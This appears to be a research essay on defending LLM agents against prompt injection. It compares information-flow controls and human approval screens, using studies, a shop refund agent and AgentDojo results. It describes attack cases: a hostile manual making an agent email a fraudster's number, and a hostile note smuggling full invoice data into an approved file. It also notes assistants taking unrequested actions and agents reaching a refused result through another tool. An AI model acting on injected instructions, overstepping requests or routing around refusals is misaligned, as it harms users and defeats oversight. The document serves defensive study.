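Users sometimes ask an agent to follow the instructions in a file, as in several AgentDojo banking tasks. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES blocks it from scheduling a payment or changing the user's details. The policy can't distinguish a payment the user wants from one an attacker has added to the file, because both reach the agent in the same way. A bank could supply information from another source, such as a list of approved payees, but the list wouldn't help with a genuine bill from a new supplier.

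Labels can also spread until nearly everything is untrusted. In one Slack task, the user named the channel, but the planner fetched the whole list of channels. Channel names count as untrusted in that environment, so the unnecessary call made the agent's context untrusted. The refund agent would have this problem across runs, because any note it saves after reading a ticket is untrusted, and so is any later run whose planner reads that note. The shop could label individual fields, hide the notes from the planner or have staff approve them, and each option needs its own tests.

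Vague requests make it hard to write a policy in the first place. If a user asks an agent to "sort out my inbox", nobody can derive a useful list of permitted actions, because a broad policy would permit almost anything and a narrow one would block most of what the user had in mind. Ma and colleagues found that attacks also tend to succeed more often on such requests. FORGE requires a policy fixed in advance, so there is no need to guess one from the request. Other systems have a language model write a policy for each task, but Palumbo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the resulting rules match what the user meant.

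Finally, a permitted action can still have harmful content. The refund agent is allowed to email the customer on the ticket, and a hostile manual could make it tell that customer to call a fraudster's number. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES blocked messages with untrusted links, but that rule wouldn't catch a phone number. A rule against all untrusted text in emails would stop the fraud, but it would also block any reply that quotes the manual.

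### When the ticket decides whether a refund is due

The refund agent can't avoid untrusted data, because its decision depends on the customer's complaint. The shop can only choose how much of the complaint may influence the planner. In a design like FIDES or CaMeL, a quarantined model reads the complaint and returns an answer from a fixed set.

| What the planner learns from the ticket | Work the agent can finish | Most a dishonest customer can gain |
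|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Acknowledging the complaint | Nothing |
| Whether the item is broken | Simple refunds | The price of their own order |
| Refund, replacement, return label or pass to staff | Most routine complaints | The most valuable of these, on their own order |
| The whole text | Any complaint | Anything the dispatcher allows |

Costa and colleagues left this method out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results may understate how much of this kind of work FIDES could do. The protection weakens as the number of questions grows. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, and a planner that acts on all of them gives an attacker far more influence than one answer would. Testers should therefore count the questions and also check the type of each answer.

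Suppose the shop receives 1,000 complaints a month and 50 are false, each about a €40 order. Ordinary code can limit what these 50 customers receive to €2,000 in total. If the quarantined model accepts 60% of the false complaints, the shop loses €1,200, and if it accepts 10%, the shop loses €200. The shop can tolerate either loss, so it doesn't need to know which to expect. A bank that let an agent approve €20,000 loans based on a model's yes-or-no answer could lose €1 million from 50 false applications, so it would have to measure how often applicants can deceive the model.

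The shop must also count the honest customers whose requests the agent can't complete under this design. For example, a customer may write that their kettle works but its lid is cracked, and ask for a new lid to be sent to their sister's address. The only answer that fits is "pass to staff". Before building anything, the shop could sort 200 old tickets by hand to see how many fit one of the other three answers.

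### Asking a person to approve

When a rule is too strict, developers usually let the agent ask someone for permission. A reviewer can catch an obviously excessive refund or an email to an unknown address, but harm that began several steps earlier is much harder to spot.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both allowed.

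In a test of how often people catch unsafe requests, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
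| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two screens is uncertain. After adjustment, the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance. The best screen also depends on software that works out the combined effect. That software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer may have no warning of the rest.

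In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though no attacker was involved. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. When a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the user, people approved 46.1%.

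A third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The higher approval rate could partly be a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for those actions. But the group also blocked only 39.6% of excessive actions overall, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed everything. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

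Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that posed little danger. But in Anthropic's study, people also approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

Reviewers may do worse in daily work than in a 20-minute experiment. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

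#### How a tester would measure approval

The shop could test its reviewers during ordinary shifts. Testers would slip a few unsafe requests into the approval queue each week, and the dispatcher would block them even if a reviewer approved them. Some should be obviously wrong, such as a €100 refund on a €40 kettle. Others should look harmless unless the reviewer checks an earlier step. The shop should keep planted requests rare, because reviewers who expect half of all requests to be attacks will be more careful than usual.

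The testers should report unsafe and legitimate approvals together, as Hossain and colleagues do, because a reviewer could avoid every unsafe approval by refusing all requests. They should repeat the test after several months to see whether staff have become careless. Even if reviewers refused all of 60 planted requests, the true rate of unsafe approvals could still be about 5%. If only two people made those decisions, the result is weak evidence of how their colleagues would perform.

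Multiplying the model's failure rate by the staff's gives the attack success rate only if the two failures are independent. If attackers hijack the model in 1% of attempts and staff approve 24% of the attackers' requests, independent failures would let 0.24% of attempts succeed. But a pretext that convinces the model may also convince a person, so the actual rate could be higher.

*Let the Agent Do It?* asks what a refusal means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. Testers should therefore let the agent continue after each refusal and check whether it gets the same result with another tool. Reviewing requests also takes staff time, about nine hours for 1,000 requests at 33 seconds each.

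### Uses that should be declined

If neither rules nor reviewers reduce the risk enough, David C of the NCSC advises considering whether the job suits a language model at all. Designers would have to ask whether they could accept the worst a hijacked agent could do with its tools. The shop might accept that risk for refunds limited to the price of an order, but not for a tool that changes the bank details for paying suppliers.

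He warns that prompt injection attacks may surge, as SQL injection attacks did, if developers put language models into most applications without designing for the risk. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had dealt with the problem. By his account, it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

Supporters of wide deployment can answer that a company should compare an agent's risk with that of the alternative. Customers lie to human staff too, and the approval studies show how often people approve bad requests. Strict limits can also backfire. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users turned off approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. An employee who can't use a restricted agent at work may paste the same data into an unrestricted one.

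That argument is good for jobs with small, reversible losses, such as refunds. It is much weaker when one successful attack could be disastrous, because an attacker can try many times with little effort. An attack that works on a popular model may also work on thousands of companies at once, whereas a fraudster usually has to deceive human staff one at a time.

### A trial on ordinary work

AgentDojo can't show how much work companies would lose, because its designers chose the mix of tasks. About a fifth of its 97 tasks are data dependent, but the share is 5% in the workspace environment and over 40% in banking and Slack. Nobody knows which of these environments a typical support desk or accounts office resembles.

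Researchers could measure how much useful work enforced limits leave possible by collecting several thousand completed jobs from different companies, with personal details removed. Before running any agent, they would write policies for each company and check whether those policies would have allowed the steps staff took. This would show how much work the rules block even for a perfect model. They would then run a current model on the same jobs with several designs, including FIDES, CaMeL and a provenance policy, and test each design against the same adaptive attackers. They should count jobs that need human approval separately and include the reviewers' time and errors.

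The results should include the value of the blocked jobs as well as their number. If controls blocked 5% of jobs but these included most of the large payments, a company would be under great pressure to make exceptions, and testers would have to measure the model's judgement on those payments. If the blocked jobs were mostly cracked lids and unusual delivery addresses, staff could handle them, and the shop could spend most of its testing budget on the dispatcher.
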